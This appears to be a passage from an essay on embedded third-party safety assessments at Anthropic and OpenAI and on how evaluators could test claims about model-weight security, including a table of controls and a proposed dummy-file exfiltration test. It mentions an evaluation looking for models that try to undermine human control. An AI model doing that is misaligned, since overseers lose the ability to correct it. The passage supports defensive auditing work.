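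The first result of this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how well the company protects weights. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removal, so readers know they are relying on METR's judgment. This is better than relying on Anthropic's alone, but readers can't check the reasoning themselves.

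OpenAI's program is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations that will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's own alignment tests.

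Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access, but many safety researchers think the company's new safety program falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it doesn't meet the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to create the program.

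These evaluators are mostly experts on model behavior, and testing weight security would require different skills and permissions. With enough access, though, an evaluator could check several of the controls directly.

| Company's claim | How an evaluator could test it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves all access | Request access without approval; compare the access log with the approvals | Whether approvers read the reasons |
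| Access expires | Try to use a permission after its end | Whether exceptions exist elsewhere |
| All copies are in the register | Search storage systems for very large files | Copies on systems outside the search |
| Outgoing data is limited | Try to send out a dummy file | Routes the evaluator didn't try |
| Nobody has stolen the weights | Review logs for signs of theft | Theft that left no record |

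The best of these tests is probably trying to steal a dummy file of random numbers as large as the real weights. RAND includes attempts of this kind in SL4, some by software and some by people looking for creative routes. The file would be worthless to a thief, so a mistake would do no harm. The evaluator could publish how much of the file got out before anyone noticed, without revealing how the company trains its models.
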